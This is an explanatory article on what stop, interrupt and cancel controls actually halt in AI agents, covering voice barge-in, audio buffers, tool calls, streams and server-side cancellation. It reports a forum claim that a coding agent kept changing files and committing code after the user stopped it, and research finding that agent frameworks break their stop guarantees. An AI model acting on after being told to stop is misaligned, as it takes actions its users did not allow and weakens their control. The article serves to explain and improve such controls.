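# What a stop control must halt in an AI agent: audio, display, queued steps and tool calls

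## What is still running when someone tells an AI agent to stop?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work on a task, such as by searching the web, running commands, editing files, sending messages or booking a room. A stop control is any button, command, spoken word or API call (a request from one program to another) that a person or program uses to ask the agent to stop. In a plain chat program, its only visible effect is to end the reply. An agent may be speaking, writing to a screen, waiting for a booking service and running a background search at the same time, and a stop control can halt some of these activities while leaving others running.

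The cancellation scope of a stop control is the set of activities it should halt. Users seldom see this scope written down, so when they press a square button or say a word, they make their own assumptions about what will stop.

### What happens inside one turn

The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools, keeps its queue and shows its output. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the user types a request, the harness combines it with the earlier conversation into a prompt and sends that to the model, which generates text piece by piece. The text can be a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a particular tool with particular inputs, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and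 queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no further tool call. Everything from the user's input to that closing message is one turn.

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that the closing message is often a minor part of the output. A coding agent's main output, for example, is the code it has changed on the user's machine.

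Harnesses overlap the work within a turn, although describing the turn as a loop suggests that its steps run one after another. Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, breaks a turn into items (a user message, an agent message, a command, a request for approval), each with its own start and completion. The end of the visible text is therefore only one of many endings within a turn.

The person can hear audio playing and see text appearing on the screen as it arrives. If the system generates speech faster than it plays it, more audio may be waiting to play. Meanwhile, the model may already be generating the next sentence or tool call.

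The rest is mostly out of sight. The harness may have a queue of tool calls that it has not sent yet, or of requests that the user typed ahead. Other tool calls may be in flight, meaning that they have been sent but have not returned. The agent may have started sub-agents, which each run their own loop on a part of the job. There may also be background processes. Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the reference page for its coding agent Claude Code, explains that the harness starts a command, gets a task number back at once, and takes new prompts from the user while the command runs. Anthropic's examples of background commands include test suites and Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud servers.

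The last category is side effects, the changes that tools make outside the agent. Reading a file has no side effects, but making a booking, sending an email or writing a file does. Unlike everything else in the turn, side effects aren't running. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places the dividing line at the commit point, after which the tool can no longer withdraw the effect by itself. An effect can be stopped until that point and only repaired after it.

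### An invented example: a hotel and an email

This example and its numbers are invented. A user asks a phone assistant to book a hotel and email the team about it. The assistant starts speaking at 2.0 s and has generated 12 s of speech by the time the user interrupts. The phone sends the booking request at 5.8 s, and the booking commits at 6.25 s. The email waits in the queue until 7.0 s. A sub-agent is searching for trains and will finish at 40 s.

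At 6.0 s the user says "stop". Playback ends at 6.2 s. A cancel message reaches the booking service at 6.3 s.

```
seconds   2.0       5.8    6.0    6.2    6.25    6.3    7.0     40.0
speech    |=======================|
booking             |====================X  commits
stop                       |--------------------->  reaches booking service
email                      <............................X  goes out
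trains                     <====================================|  ends

X = a side effect     < = already there when the user speaks
(the spacing is not to scale)
```

The phone falls silent at 6.2 s, and this is how things stand at that moment:

| Activity | State at 6.2 s | What follows if nothing else intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech from the speaker | Ended | Silence |
| Speech generated ahead | 7.8 s of it, unheard | Stays in the buffer until something discards it |
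| Hotel booking | In flight for 0.4 s, not committed | Commits at 6.25 s |
| Cancel message | On its way | Arrives at 6.3 s, 0.05 s after the commit |
| Email to the team | In the queue | Goes out at 7.0 s |
| Train search | Running | Continues for another 33.8 s |
| Side effects | None | A booking at 6.25 s, an email at 7.0 s |

The last row is the most worrying because both side effects happen after the assistant goes quiet. A user who puts the phone away at 6.2 s has every reason to believe that no hotel room has been booked, but the booking goes through 50 milliseconds later.

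The remaining actions also differ in how hard they are to stop. The email is easy because it sits in the harness's own queue for another 0.8 s, and the harness can delete it without involving an outside party. The train search has more than half a minute left to run, but the harness started it and so should be able to end it. Only the booking is hard to stop in time, because the cancel message would have had to arrive within a quarter of a second of the user's stop command. If the email still goes out at 7.0 s, the cause is a cancellation scope that omits the queue, not network delay.

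Or somebody left it out on purpose. Whether the email should go out depends on what the user meant.

### Six requests that people call "stop"

"Stop" in the hotel example could be any of the following.

| The person means | What should end | What should go on |
|---|---|---|
| Be quiet | The sound | The booking, the email, the train search |
| Drop this answer | The sound, the unheard speech, the text still being generated | Work already under way for the task |
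| Abandon this task | Everything that serves the trip | Any other job the agent has in hand |
| Halt everything | All activity, including other jobs and background processes | Nothing |
| Pause | The start of anything new, for now | The task itself, later, from the same place |
| Undo | The effects that have already landed | The new actions needed to reverse them |

Neither "be quiet" nor "undo" is a request to halt work. A person on a train who wants silence may still want the agent to book the hotel, while reversing that booking requires more work from the agent, because somebody has to contact the hotel. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions by how far they can be reversed. Creating a file can be reversed exactly by deleting it, but a booked ticket can only be cancelled for a fee, and a sent email can only be followed by a correction. An agent that obeys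 "halt everything" to the letter therefore can't carry out "undo".

The reading of "stop" with the most at stake is "halt everything", which Khan defines as the run having no further effects once the caller has observed the stop. People expect roughly this from the names of these controls, but Khan tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and reports that none fully kept the guarantees that their stop, pause and timeout controls imply.

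Researchers who study interruptions have their own lists, which widen the range further. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) separates additions to a request, revisions of it and retractions, and tests agents built on six language models on web tasks. Even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions that the user had just overturned. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) includes a "hard interrupt" that forces a model to end its reasoning and give an answer. In that case, stopping means "stop thinking and talk", nearly the opposite of what the person with the phone wanted. Zhai and colleagues use "cancellation" for the withdrawal of a single requirement, such as "Forget the email", which leaves the hotel in place.

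### Why one word is not enough

Voice assistants can treat several of these meanings as a single command. ServiceNow's *Supported Alexa intents* covers a business chat service that people can use through Amazon's Alexa, where "pause", "shut up" and "never mind" all end both the conversation and the Alexa session. In the sample code in Amazon's *Implement the Built-in Intents*, "cancel" and "stop" share one handler, which replies "Goodbye!" The same word can also have different effects in different skills (Alexa apps). According to Amazon's *Tips for Using Built-in Intents for Your Skill*, "cancel" may take the user out of a skill or leave the user inside it. This is harmless for a weather forecast, because nothing else is running, but if a booking is in progress, ending the conversation doesn't tell the user whether the booking will still go through.

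Coding agents instead have separate controls for stopping different things. In Claude Code, pressing Esc interrupts the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far. Pressing Ctrl+X Ctrl+K twice within three seconds kills the session's background sub-agents. Pressing Esc twice can restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. Ctrl+L redraws the screen without stopping anything. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents the interface that other programs use to control Codex. The interface has separate calls to interrupt a turn, stop background terminals, kill a process and drop recent turns from the agent's context. Another call adds an instruction to a running turn without ending it, for the very common case where a user says "stop" but wants the agent to do the task differently.

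Splitting the controls makes it possible to state what each one stops, but users may not know it. Cognition's *keyboard shortcuts* for the command-line version of its agent Devin lists Esc as the key that interrupts the agent while it works. In the panel that lists sub-agents, Esc closes the panel, and x cancels the selected sub-agent. xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts* for its coding agent likewise lists separate views for queued prompts and background tasks. A user in a hurry has to know which kind of activity is causing the trouble before choosing a key.

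What a control stops can also change while its name stays the same. Pressing Ctrl+C during a Codex turn used to kill background processes too, until a code change, *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, left them running. In *Background Terminal* (2026), Daniel Vaughan calls this an improvement because a development server now survives when the user interrupts the agent. He is right for users who only want to redirect the agent. But the same keypress now stops less, even though the turn still ends with the status "interrupted". Users end the background terminals with the cleanup command, which the same change renamed "/stop".

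A thread on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows a conflict between two of these meanings, ending the turn and halting everything. In *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, a user of a June 2026 version reports that the agent went on changing files and even committing code (recording changes in the project's history) after the user had stopped it. Nobody in the thread confirms the full account, and Cursor's support staff reply that the two requests the user cited had completed normally on Cursor's side. They do acknowledge that the Stop button only ends the turn, and that any command that has already started may still run to its end. The user answers that there should be a reliable way to stop all of the agent's activity at once.

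An undefined scope therefore causes harm even when every component works as intended. No speech recogniser or button can tell from the word "stop" alone whether the user means "be quiet" or "abandon this task". The product has to define the scope in advance and explain it to the user, offer separate controls, or ask the user which they mean.

### From seconds to hours

The hotel example is over in 40 seconds, and the worst outcome is an unwanted room and an awkward email. Zhai and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that coding agents "routinely execute multi-step workflows spanning minutes to hours". They offer no measurement for this, but products are already designed for people to walk away. Chen explained in February 2026 that the web version of Codex keeps its state on the server so that work continues when the browser tab disappears. Closing the tab therefore doesn't stop the agent, though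 many people would take it for the most final stop available to them.

The longer an agent runs, the more work there is to halt, and the less of it the user has seen start. A list of running work helps only partly. Anthropic's Claude Code shows users every background session they have started across all their projects, but it doesn't separately list the sub-agents those sessions start. Someone who returns after two hours and types "stop" is trying to halt work that began while they were away, some of which may not be listed.

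## Why can a voice agent fall silent while its work goes on?

In the hotel example, the phone goes quiet at 6.2 seconds and the booking commits 50 milliseconds later, although no part of the system has failed. When a user talks over a voice agent, the agent stops speaking and listens, which engineers call barge-in. The software stops the speech by emptying the audio buffers between the model and the loudspeaker, but the booking runs in a different program. In many voice systems, the interruption reaches that program only if a developer has written code to pass it on.

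### Barge-in in telephone menus

Barge-in comes from automated phone lines, where a caller who already knows the number for "billing" doesn't want to sit through the whole menu. VoiceXML 2.0 is a language for writing such phone services, standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium in 2004. It lets developers turn barge-in on or off for each prompt and choose what counts as an interruption. With the "speech" setting, any detected speech or key press ends the prompt, even if the system can't recognise it. With the "hotword" setting, the prompt continues until the caller says something the system is set to recognise, so a cough doesn't cut it off.

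VoiceXML also limits what a caller can interrupt. A service is always either waiting for input or acting on input it already has, and the caller can interrupt it only while it waits. The code that runs between waits always finishes. Phone menus mostly played a prompt, took an answer and moved on, so the prompt was usually the only thing to stop. An agent can talk and book a room at the same time, but barge-in still mostly affects the talking.

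### From the user's first syllable to silence

An interruption starts with voice activity detection (VAD), software that judges whether the sound from the microphone is speech. VAD is on by default in OpenAI's Realtime API, which developers' programs use to hold spoken conversations with a model. The simpler version detects speech by volume, with a threshold that OpenAI sets at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher threshold requires a louder voice. The equivalent setting in Google's Gemini Live API is the length of speech that must accumulate before it counts as a start. A lower value catches shorter utterances but also produces more false positives, according to Google's *Live API* reference.

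Speech detection alone doesn't show whether the user means to interrupt. In the pipeline that LiveKit describes for LiveKit Agents, its framework for building voice agents, voice activity detection (VAD) runs first. If it detects speech while the agent is speaking, the software then decides whether the user means to interrupt, and stops the agent only if so. LiveKit trained an audio model to make this decision from the first few hundred milliseconds of the user's speech, using features such as how sharply it begins and how long it lasts. The agent may keep talking over the user during that time.

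The device can then silence its own speaker without waiting for a server. Deepgram's *Interruption handling*, a guide to the company's speech generator, places this step before any message to the server, because the server's reply is used only to update the record of the conversation.

Stopping the audio player does not delete speech that is waiting to be played. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference*, the Gemini model generates speech as fast as it can rather than at the speed of talking, so the client (the program on the user's side of the connection) may have a queue of unplayed speech. When the server reports that the user has interrupted, the client should empty this queue. If it only pauses the player, the old sentence resumes the next time the agent speaks.

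Where the queue sits depends on the connection. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* distinguishes two arrangements:

- Over WebRTC, the technology for live calls in web browsers, and SIP, a protocol for internet telephony, OpenAI's server manages the output buffer. It can therefore work out how much the user has heard and cut the rest by itself.
- Over a WebSocket, a general-purpose two-way connection, the client manages playback, so the client has to stop the sound and report how much of it played.

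A telephone line can add another buffer. If a developer relays the audio from the WebSocket to a carrier such as Twilio, the caller keeps hearing whatever the carrier has already received. The developer's program has to tell the carrier to discard that audio, and Twilio has a separate "clear" message for this. Some audio will also be in transit between machines. Deepgram tells developers to drop any frames (short pieces of audio) that arrive after the interrupt request, since these would otherwise play as a fragment of the abandoned sentence.

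In *Livekit interrupt logic*, a user on LiveKit's forum compares the audio that Gemini sent with the audio of the call, and finds that Gemini's sentence ran well past the word at which the call audio cut off. Repeated cut-offs made the agent stutter, so the user wanted the speech that had already arrived to play to its end. This is only one report, but it fits the design, in which the model generates speech seconds before it is played and the framework discards the audio that hasn't been played at a cut-off.

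If the model is still generating, the system also cancels its response, though this may not end the computation behind it. Finally, the system corrects the conversation record so that later replies build on what the user heard rather than what the model generated.

### What each of OpenAI's controls halts

The Realtime API divides this work among one setting and three events, an event being a message that the client sends to the server.

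| Control | What it does | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| `interrupt_response`, a setting that is on by default | Cancels the current response when VAD detects speech | Responses outside the main conversation; audio that a WebSocket client already holds |
| `response.cancel` | Cancels a response that is still in progress | Audio already waiting to play |
| `output_audio_buffer.clear` | Discards unplayed audio on the server and shortens the record to match | A response still in progress, which needs `response.cancel` |
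| `conversation.item.truncate` | Removes unheard speech from the record | The sound itself, which the client has to stop |

The exception in the first row applies to extra responses that a developer runs alongside the main conversation, for instance to classify a call as "support" or "sales". A user who starts talking doesn't cancel those. For the third row, the documentation is inconsistent about SIP. OpenAI gives `output_audio_buffer.clear` as a step for both WebRTC and SIP, but Microsoft, which documents the same events, restricts it to WebRTC, as does *Class RealtimeClientEvent*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library. Anyone building a phone service over SIP should test the command there.

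None of the four stops the hotel booking, because the booking function runs in the developer's own program, which is the harness here. The model only requests the function, and OpenAI's server never runs it.

In OpenAI's worked example, the response that contains the function call already has the status "completed" when the developer's program reads it. If the booking follows this pattern, the response that requested it has finished before the booking starts, so `response.cancel` has nothing to cancel. When a WebSocket client detects an interruption, OpenAI's procedure is to stop playback, note how much the user heard and shorten the record, but it has no step for a function that is already running. A developer who wants the user's voice to stop the booking has to write the code for that.

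OpenAI is more explicit about its newer voice model. Its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) introduced a model that can listen and speak at the same time and hands reasoning and actions to other models and tools. In its guide to this arrangement, OpenAI warns developers, "Interrupting the spoken conversation leaves backend work running." A developer's program can tell GPT-Live to stop talking about a request, but that doesn't cancel the work either.

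### Cutting 12 seconds of speech down to 4.2

In the hotel example the assistant starts speaking at 2.0 s and stops at 6.2 s, so the user hears 4.2 s out of the 12 s that the model has generated. Over a WebSocket, the client would report this as follows:

```json
{
  "type": "conversation.item.truncate",
  "item_id": "item_hotel",
  "content_index": 0,
  "audio_end_ms": 4200
}
```

The Realtime API's standard format has 24,000 samples per second, so the client should find that it has played 100,800 samples (4.2 s) and discard the other 187,200. Counting samples is safer than relying on when VAD detected speech. That happened at 6.0 s, when only 4.0 s of audio had played, so a client that reported 4000 ms would delete 0.2 s that the user heard.

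Failing to truncate at all does more damage. Suppose the assistant mentions, nine seconds into its speech, that the room is non-refundable, but the user never hears this. Without truncation, the warning stays in the record, and the model will later reply as if the user knows about it. Truncation removes the warning from the record, so the assistant can give it again.

The text is harder to correct than the audio. OpenAI explains that the model doesn't have the information to align the transcript precisely with the sound. Truncation removes the text of the unheard part but doesn't return a transcript that ends at the right word. Deepgram's speech generator returns the words the user heard and the words that remained, if the client reports how far playback got.

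Deepgram counts that position from the start of the session's audio, whereas OpenAI counts from the start of the message. If the assistant had already spoken for 30 s in earlier turns, the client should send Deepgram 34,200. A client that restarts its count every turn would send 4,200, and Deepgram would ignore the request if an earlier interruption had already reached a later position. The user wouldn't notice, because the device would already have silenced its speaker, but the server would keep generating speech.

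Truncation applies to the audio of one message. The function call is a separate item in the conversation, so the request to book the hotel stays in the record even when the audio is truncated correctly.

### What happens to a running tool when the user speaks

Google's Gemini Live API does more than OpenAI's to connect interrupting the agent's speech with cancelling its work. When voice activity detection (VAD) registers an interruption, the server discards any pending function calls and sends their IDs to the client. According to Google Cloud, this message means that the calls should not have run and that the client should cancel them. If the calls have already had side effects, the client "may attempt to undo" them. The message cannot itself stop the tool's code, which runs on the developer's side. The developer must have written code to act on the message, and whether a running tool can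 be stopped depends on the tool.

Another Google page, Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API*, seems to conflict with this. It describes tool execution as "completely independent of chat turns". In its example, a user asks for a flight to New York, and the assistant replies that it is booking the ticket. The user then asks what time it is there and gets an answer while the booking continues.

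The two descriptions are compatible, because the cancellation message occurs only when the user interrupts the model's turn, and in the example the assistant has finished its sentence. If the user asked the same question half a second earlier, while the assistant was still saying "please wait", it would be an interruption, and on a literal reading of the reference, the server would discard the pending flight booking. Whether the booking is cancelled might therefore depend on when the user speaks, so a developer should test this with each model before relying on either behaviour. According to an answer on LiveKit's forum, *Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call*, Gemini 2.5 Live keeps talking during a tool call, while a preview version of Gemini 3.1 waits for the result.

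Deepgram also sells a complete voice agent service. To reply quickly, the agent starts preparing its answer before the speech recogniser has confirmed that the user has finished speaking. The service used to hold back the audio until that confirmation but send function calls at once. If a user said "Book the Grand", paused for breath and added "if it has parking", the service could have sent the booking during the pause. In September 2026 Deepgram added a setting called `defer_until_eot` (end of turn). According to the company's *Hold a function call until the user’s turn is confirmed*, a function with this setting waits for the confirmation, and if the user keeps talking, the service discards the call before it runs.

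The setting is off by default, and developers turn it on for one function at a time, so a harmless search can go ahead while a booking waits. It wouldn't have helped in the hotel example, because the user's turn had ended before the assistant began to speak at 2.0 s, and the booking didn't go out until 5.8 s. For interruptions that come after the turn is confirmed, Deepgram now sends the client a `FunctionCallCancelled` message with the name and ID of the call. Like Google's notice, this message reaches only the developer's program.

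In LiveKit Agents, a tool by default keeps running in the background after the accompanying speech ends, and returns its result to the model when it finishes. To stop sooner, the tool's code has to check for an interruption. A web search tool, for example, can wait for either the search results or an interruption of the agent's speech, and cancel the search if the interruption comes first. The developer can also forbid interruptions while the tool runs.

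LiveKit and another framework, Pipecat, can also let the model cancel tool calls. LiveKit's *Async tools* describes built-in tools with which the model can list the asynchronous calls still running and cancel any that the developer hasn't made non-cancellable. Pipecat's *async_tool_cancellation* specifies that a function gets a matching cancel tool only if the developer registers it as cancellable. In both frameworks, the model cancels a call this way only if it infers from the conversation that the user no longer wants the work.

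In Voiceflow, developers build an agent as a chain of steps, and an interruption ends the whole turn. If the user interrupts during a slow API call, none of the later steps run, including the model prompt that would have come next, but the API request already sent may still reach its destination.

ElevenLabs lets developers control whether the user can interrupt the agent at all. ElevenLabs' *Tool interruptions* lists "allow" as the default, even while a tool is running. Developers can instead suppress interruptions while the tool runs, or for the whole turn, so that the user hears a payment confirmation or legal disclaimer in full.

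| Product | Default | What a developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-Live | Interrupting speech leaves backend work running | Cancellation in the developer's own program |
| Google, Gemini Live API | The server discards pending calls and sends the client their IDs | Code that stops the tool, or tries to undo its effects |
| LiveKit Agents | The tool continues in the background | A check for interruption inside the tool, or a ban on interrupting it |
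| Pipecat | The model gets no cancel tool for a running function | Registration of the function as cancellable |
| Voiceflow | The turn ends and its later steps don't run | |
| Deepgram's voice agent | Calls go out at once; the client gets a notice if the user speaks again | A hold on chosen functions until the user's turn is confirmed |
| ElevenLabs | The user can interrupt while a tool runs | Suppression of interruptions during the tool or the whole turn |

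Moving an agent from one of these products to another can therefore change what happens to a half-finished booking, even if the booking code stays the same.

### Why an "mm-hm" should not cancel a booking

Most of these defaults let work continue when speech is interrupted, with good reason. People cough while they listen, say "mm-hm" to show they are following, and talk to others in the room. LiveKit lists typing, music and chatter among the sounds that an agent can mistake for an interruption, and observes that an agent which yields to all of them becomes "jittery and robotic". If each of these sounds also cancelled the running tool, a cough could stop a hotel booking and lose the user the room. A false alarm that stops only the speech delays the user by a few seconds, because the assistant can repeat itself.

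Other interruptions are real but have nothing to do with the task. A person who asks for the time in New York still wants the flight. So does a person who cuts in with "yes, yes, go on" to speed things up.

Slow tool calls are another reason to let work continue when the agent stops speaking. A search for live flight prices may take ten seconds, which is a long silence on a phone call. Google Cloud notes that people fill such silences with "hello?" or "are you there?", which can lead the model to issue the same function call again. An agent that cancelled its work on any speech would drop the search at the first "hello?", and the user would have to wait another ten seconds.

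How strong the case is depends on the tool, which a small calculation can show. Let *p* be the share of interruptions in which the user really does mean "abandon this task". Let *G* be the cost of going on when the user wanted the task to stop, and *S* the cost of stopping when the user wanted it to go on. Going on is the better default when

*p* × *G* < (1 − *p*) × *S*, which is the same as *p* < *S* / (*S* + *G*).

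Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unwanted web search wastes 4 cents, while having to restart a wanted one annoys the user as much as losing $1. The agent should then continue the search when interrupted unless more than 96% of interruptions mean "abandon". For a hotel room booking with an $80 cancellation fee and a $4 nuisance for starting over, the limit falls to just under 5%. This calculation assumes that a cancellation would arrive in time, which it doesn't in the hotel example. Because the limits differ so much, a single default for all tools will be wrong for some of them, and per-tool settings like Deepgram's and ElevenLabs' make more sense.

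### What the separation costs when the user meant the task

When a user says "stop", the assistant goes silent whether the user wanted to stop the hotel booking or only wanted quiet. The silence makes it seem that the booking has stopped, even if it is still going on. If the assistant had kept talking, the user would at least have known to try again.

The user may then hear the result of the booking at an awkward moment or not at all. The Gemini Live API lets developers choose how the model handles a late result. The model can interrupt the conversation to report it, wait for a pause, or add it to its context without saying anything. Google Cloud recommends one of the last two options for background tasks, which is sensible in ordinary use. But if the user said "stop" and the booking went through anyway, a model set to add the result silently won't tell the user unless asked, so the user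 may first learn of the booking from the hotel.

A LiveKit user describes a mild case of silence during ongoing work in *Guys I have a problem*. The agent stopped talking during a tool call, and according to the log, the system had cancelled the speech after an interruption. The user learned that the tool call had finished only by talking to the agent again. The thread doesn't establish a cause, and the user wasn't trying to stop the call, but a user who was would have had no more information about whether it was still running.

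If the user asks again, with a question like "did you stop that?", the agent might make a second booking. LiveKit warns that while an ordinary blocking tool is running, the call doesn't appear in the model's context, so the model tends to call the tool a second time. LiveKit's remedy is to have the tool report its progress while it runs, so the model has accurate information to give the user.

Suppressing interruptions makes matters worse for this user. The settings that keep a cough from interrupting a payment confirmation also block someone who has just noticed that the amount is wrong, when an objection would be most useful.

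Developers can fix much of this, but they have to do it themselves. OpenAI tells developers using GPT-Live to manage cancellation in the backend and to confirm that it succeeded before the assistant announces it. If a user changes an appointment from Friday to Thursday, OpenAI advises using Thursday from then on and ignoring any results from the Friday request. This keeps the conversation consistent, but if the Friday request has already gone through, ignoring its result leaves the user with two appointments until something cancels one of them.

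## Does clearing the screen or closing the stream stop the model?

When a user presses Stop in a text chat, the words stop arriving. They had been coming through a stream, a connection that the server holds open while it sends the answer piece by piece. Any of four things may have happened, and the user can't tell them apart:

1. The interface stops drawing text.
2. The client closes its connection.
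3. The server aborts the request and schedules no more work for it.
4. The GPU, the chip that runs the model, finishes the step it is working on.

Each can happen without the next, because a different program or machine handles each one and something has to pass the news along.

### From the button to the GPU

An ordinary bug can break the first link. In *Can't stop ai bot streaming*, a thread on the support forum for the Discourse forum software, Don reports that an AI bot had been writing random text for over an hour. Each click on the pause button stopped it for about a second. A developer reproduced the fault, wrote that "cancel is not canceling", and traced it to code he had recently reorganised. Restarting the container, the isolated environment the software ran in, ended the stream.

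Whether closing the stream stops the model often depends on settings that the user never sees. The AI SDK is Vercel's library for building chat applications. Its *Stopping Streams* explains that the library's `stop()` function closes the browser's connection. The server must then detect the disconnection and raise an abort signal, which the developer's code must forward to the model call. On Vercel's own hosting, this works only in the Node.js runtime, and only for functions where the developer has turned on `supportsCancellation`. Otherwise, the text stops on the screen, but the server may keep generating.

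The company running the model must also react to the closed connection. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek among those that stop processing and billing immediately when a stream is closed. It lists others, including Google, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock, where the model keeps running and the customer pays for the complete answer. Such lists go out of date quickly, so developers should test the provider they use.

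Even a server that aborts promptly can't cancel work it has already sent to the GPU. A model first reads the prompt (prefill), then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Writing each token is a short step, but a prefill step can cover thousands of tokens. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that prefill steps of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens took 0.7, 1.5 and 3.9 seconds, respectively, to return control to the server.

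A few seconds of wasted GPU time cost money but do the user no other harm, unless the output still reaches someone, or the server never received the abort and the model makes another tool call.

### Designs that keep generating on purpose

A closed connection is a poor stop signal because connections also close by accident, such as when a phone locks, a train enters a tunnel, or someone refreshes the page. Losing an answer that takes ten minutes to produce is a serious nuisance, so several products let the model keep running after the connection closes.

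OpenAI's *Background mode* describes one such design for the Responses API, the company's interface for requesting model output. A developer sets `background` to true, receives an ID, and checks the status until the response is no longer "queued" or "in_progress". If the connection drops, the response continues. To stop it, the developer sends a cancel call with the ID and can safely repeat it. According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, this call works only for responses created in background mode. To cancel a synchronous response, the developer closes the connection.

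Dropping the connection therefore ends an ordinary response but leaves a background one running. If an app's stop button only closes the connection, it will no longer stop the response once a developer switches the app to background mode, even though the button's code hasn't changed.

A cancel call may not end the work either. *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API* (Jha, 2025) describes a test on Microsoft's Azure, which hosts OpenAI's models. Jha sent GPT-4.1 a prompt that would need 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, cancelled within a second, and saw the status "cancelled". A few minutes later the status had changed to "completed" and the full answer was available. A volunteer moderator replied that cancellation is "best effort" and advised clients to keep track of which jobs they had cancelled and discard late results. This is one user's report from July 2025, and the reply isn't an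 official Microsoft statement.

The other design is the resumable stream, in which the server stores the output as the model produces it so that a returning browser can pick it up again. The AI SDK's documentation gives conflicting advice on whether an app can combine this with a stop button. The version 5 *Chatbot Resume Streams* said the two were incompatible, and *Stopping Streams* still tells developers to choose one. But the current *Chatbot Resume Streams* and *Abort and resumable streams* explain how to combine them.

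Stopping and resuming can be combined if stopping has its own route to the server. With resumption on, `stop()` counts as a disconnection, so the model may keep writing and the browser may reconnect to the answer the user stopped. The developer therefore adds a stop endpoint on the server that saves the partial answer, cancels the work and clears the record of the active stream. The library has no general way to cancel the work, because the method depends on whether the work runs as a model request, a queued job or something else. AI SDK also advises against reconnecting automatically after a stop until the user sends another message or asks to retry.

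If a user presses Stop and immediately sends a corrected question, the stop request may reach the server after the second answer has begun and cancel that answer instead of the first. To prevent this, the browser can send the ID of the stream to stop, and the server ignores the request if a newer stream has replaced that one. But nothing in the sample code then cancels the first answer, which may run to its end even though the server replies `success: true`.

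Other libraries make the same distinction under different names. In LangChain's library for agent applications, `stop()` cancels the run on the server by default, and `disconnect()` leaves it running. A developer who switches libraries can therefore keep a call to `stop()` and get the opposite result. TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)* describes runs that keep writing to a log after the client disconnects and end early only on a real cancellation or a failure.

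TanStack's *Takeover & Detached Runs (Advanced)* explains that closing a coding agent's output stream doesn't kill the agent's process. By default, TanStack's software therefore destroys the whole sandbox, the closed environment the agent works in, whenever the connection aborts. That is the right response when a user cancels, but a page refresh would also destroy the sandbox, so TanStack added a mode that leaves it running after a disconnection.

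| Arrangement | If the connection closes | What cancels the work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, synchronous response | Cancels the response | Closing the connection |
| OpenAI, background response | Response continues | The cancel call |
| AI SDK without resumption | Generation stops only if the server forwards the abort signal | `stop()`, under the same condition |
| AI SDK with resumption | Generation continues | A stop endpoint that the developer writes |
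| LangChain, after `disconnect()` | Run continues | `stop()` |
| TanStack, durable run | Run continues | An explicit abort |

### Requests, versions and the right to publish

All these designs try to end the old work. RETIRE, which Zhang and colleagues built at NVIDIA, also deals with work that hasn't ended yet. It is a modified version of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers.

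In their example, a coding agent is reading a project so it can change the API. The user interrupts and asks it to keep the existing API and change only the code behind it. Text already waiting for delivery belongs to the abandoned plan and shouldn't reach the user. But both plans need the same project files, and reading them again would be wasteful. The results of reading them are in the key/value (KV) cache, where the model stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them.

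On an ordinary server, a request has a place in the schedule and a share of memory, and its output counts as valid for as long as the request exists. RETIRE still allocates resources by request, but it uses an execution version, a number attached to each attempt at a task, to decide whether output can be published. When the harness replaces the plan, the number goes up by one, and output with the old number can no longer be published, even if the GPU is still producing it. One version can cover several requests if they all serve the same plan.

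The replacement has five stages:

1. **Advance** raises the version number. From then on, the server rejects output from the old version.
2. **Fence** stops the server from launching further steps for the old version and makes sure that its remaining work can no longer write to memory the new version will use.
3. **Align** compares the old and new prompts, finds the longest completed opening that they share, and checks that the stored results are safe to reuse.
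4. **Resume** starts the new version from those results, so that the model has to process only the part that changed.
5. **Reclaim** frees the old version's memory in the background, while the new version is already running.

The server checks the number when it schedules work, when the model finishes a step, when output joins the delivery queue, and again on delivery. The last check matters because output can be valid when it joins the queue and obsolete by the time it leaves. In simplified form:

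```
when the harness replaces the plan:
    current_version = current_version + 1

when a piece of output is about to be delivered:
    if piece.version == current_version:  deliver it
    else:                                 discard it
```

If the user interrupts during version 7, the system discards everything in the queue labeled 7, however long the GPU takes to finish.

In 18 trials with vLLM's ordinary abort, the receiving programs got 170 tokens from abandoned answers after those answers had been replaced, an average of more than nine per trial. With the check, they got none. Nine tokens are only a few stray words to a person, but they could be the end of a tool call, which a harness reading the same stream might then run.

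The fence stage cut the time to close off a long prefill from 3,213 to 129 milliseconds. The user gains proportionally less because the new answer still takes time to compute. In the same test, the whole transition fell from 14.6 to 9.86 seconds. In another test, with a shorter wait, the time to the first token of the new answer fell from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds, with a median saving of 17.1%. More of that saving came from reusing the shared opening than from stopping the old work sooner. When vLLM's own cache still held all the shared text, RETIRE was 1 to 2% slower. Its checks slow answer generation by about 1% when nobody interrupts.

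Zhang and colleagues then replayed interruptions from a month of recorded coding-agent use. The recordings included 751 cases where a user or program aborted a turn and started another. They chose the busiest two minutes, which contained three bursts of eight interruptions each.

| | vLLM's ordinary abort | RETIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete tokens delivered | 40,499 | 0 |
| Final versions that produced output | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
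| Useful tokens per second | 9.77 | 54.0 |

With the ordinary abort, up to 22 abandoned executions ran at once and delayed the answers users were still waiting for. Each time a user corrects an agent, they can therefore make it slower.

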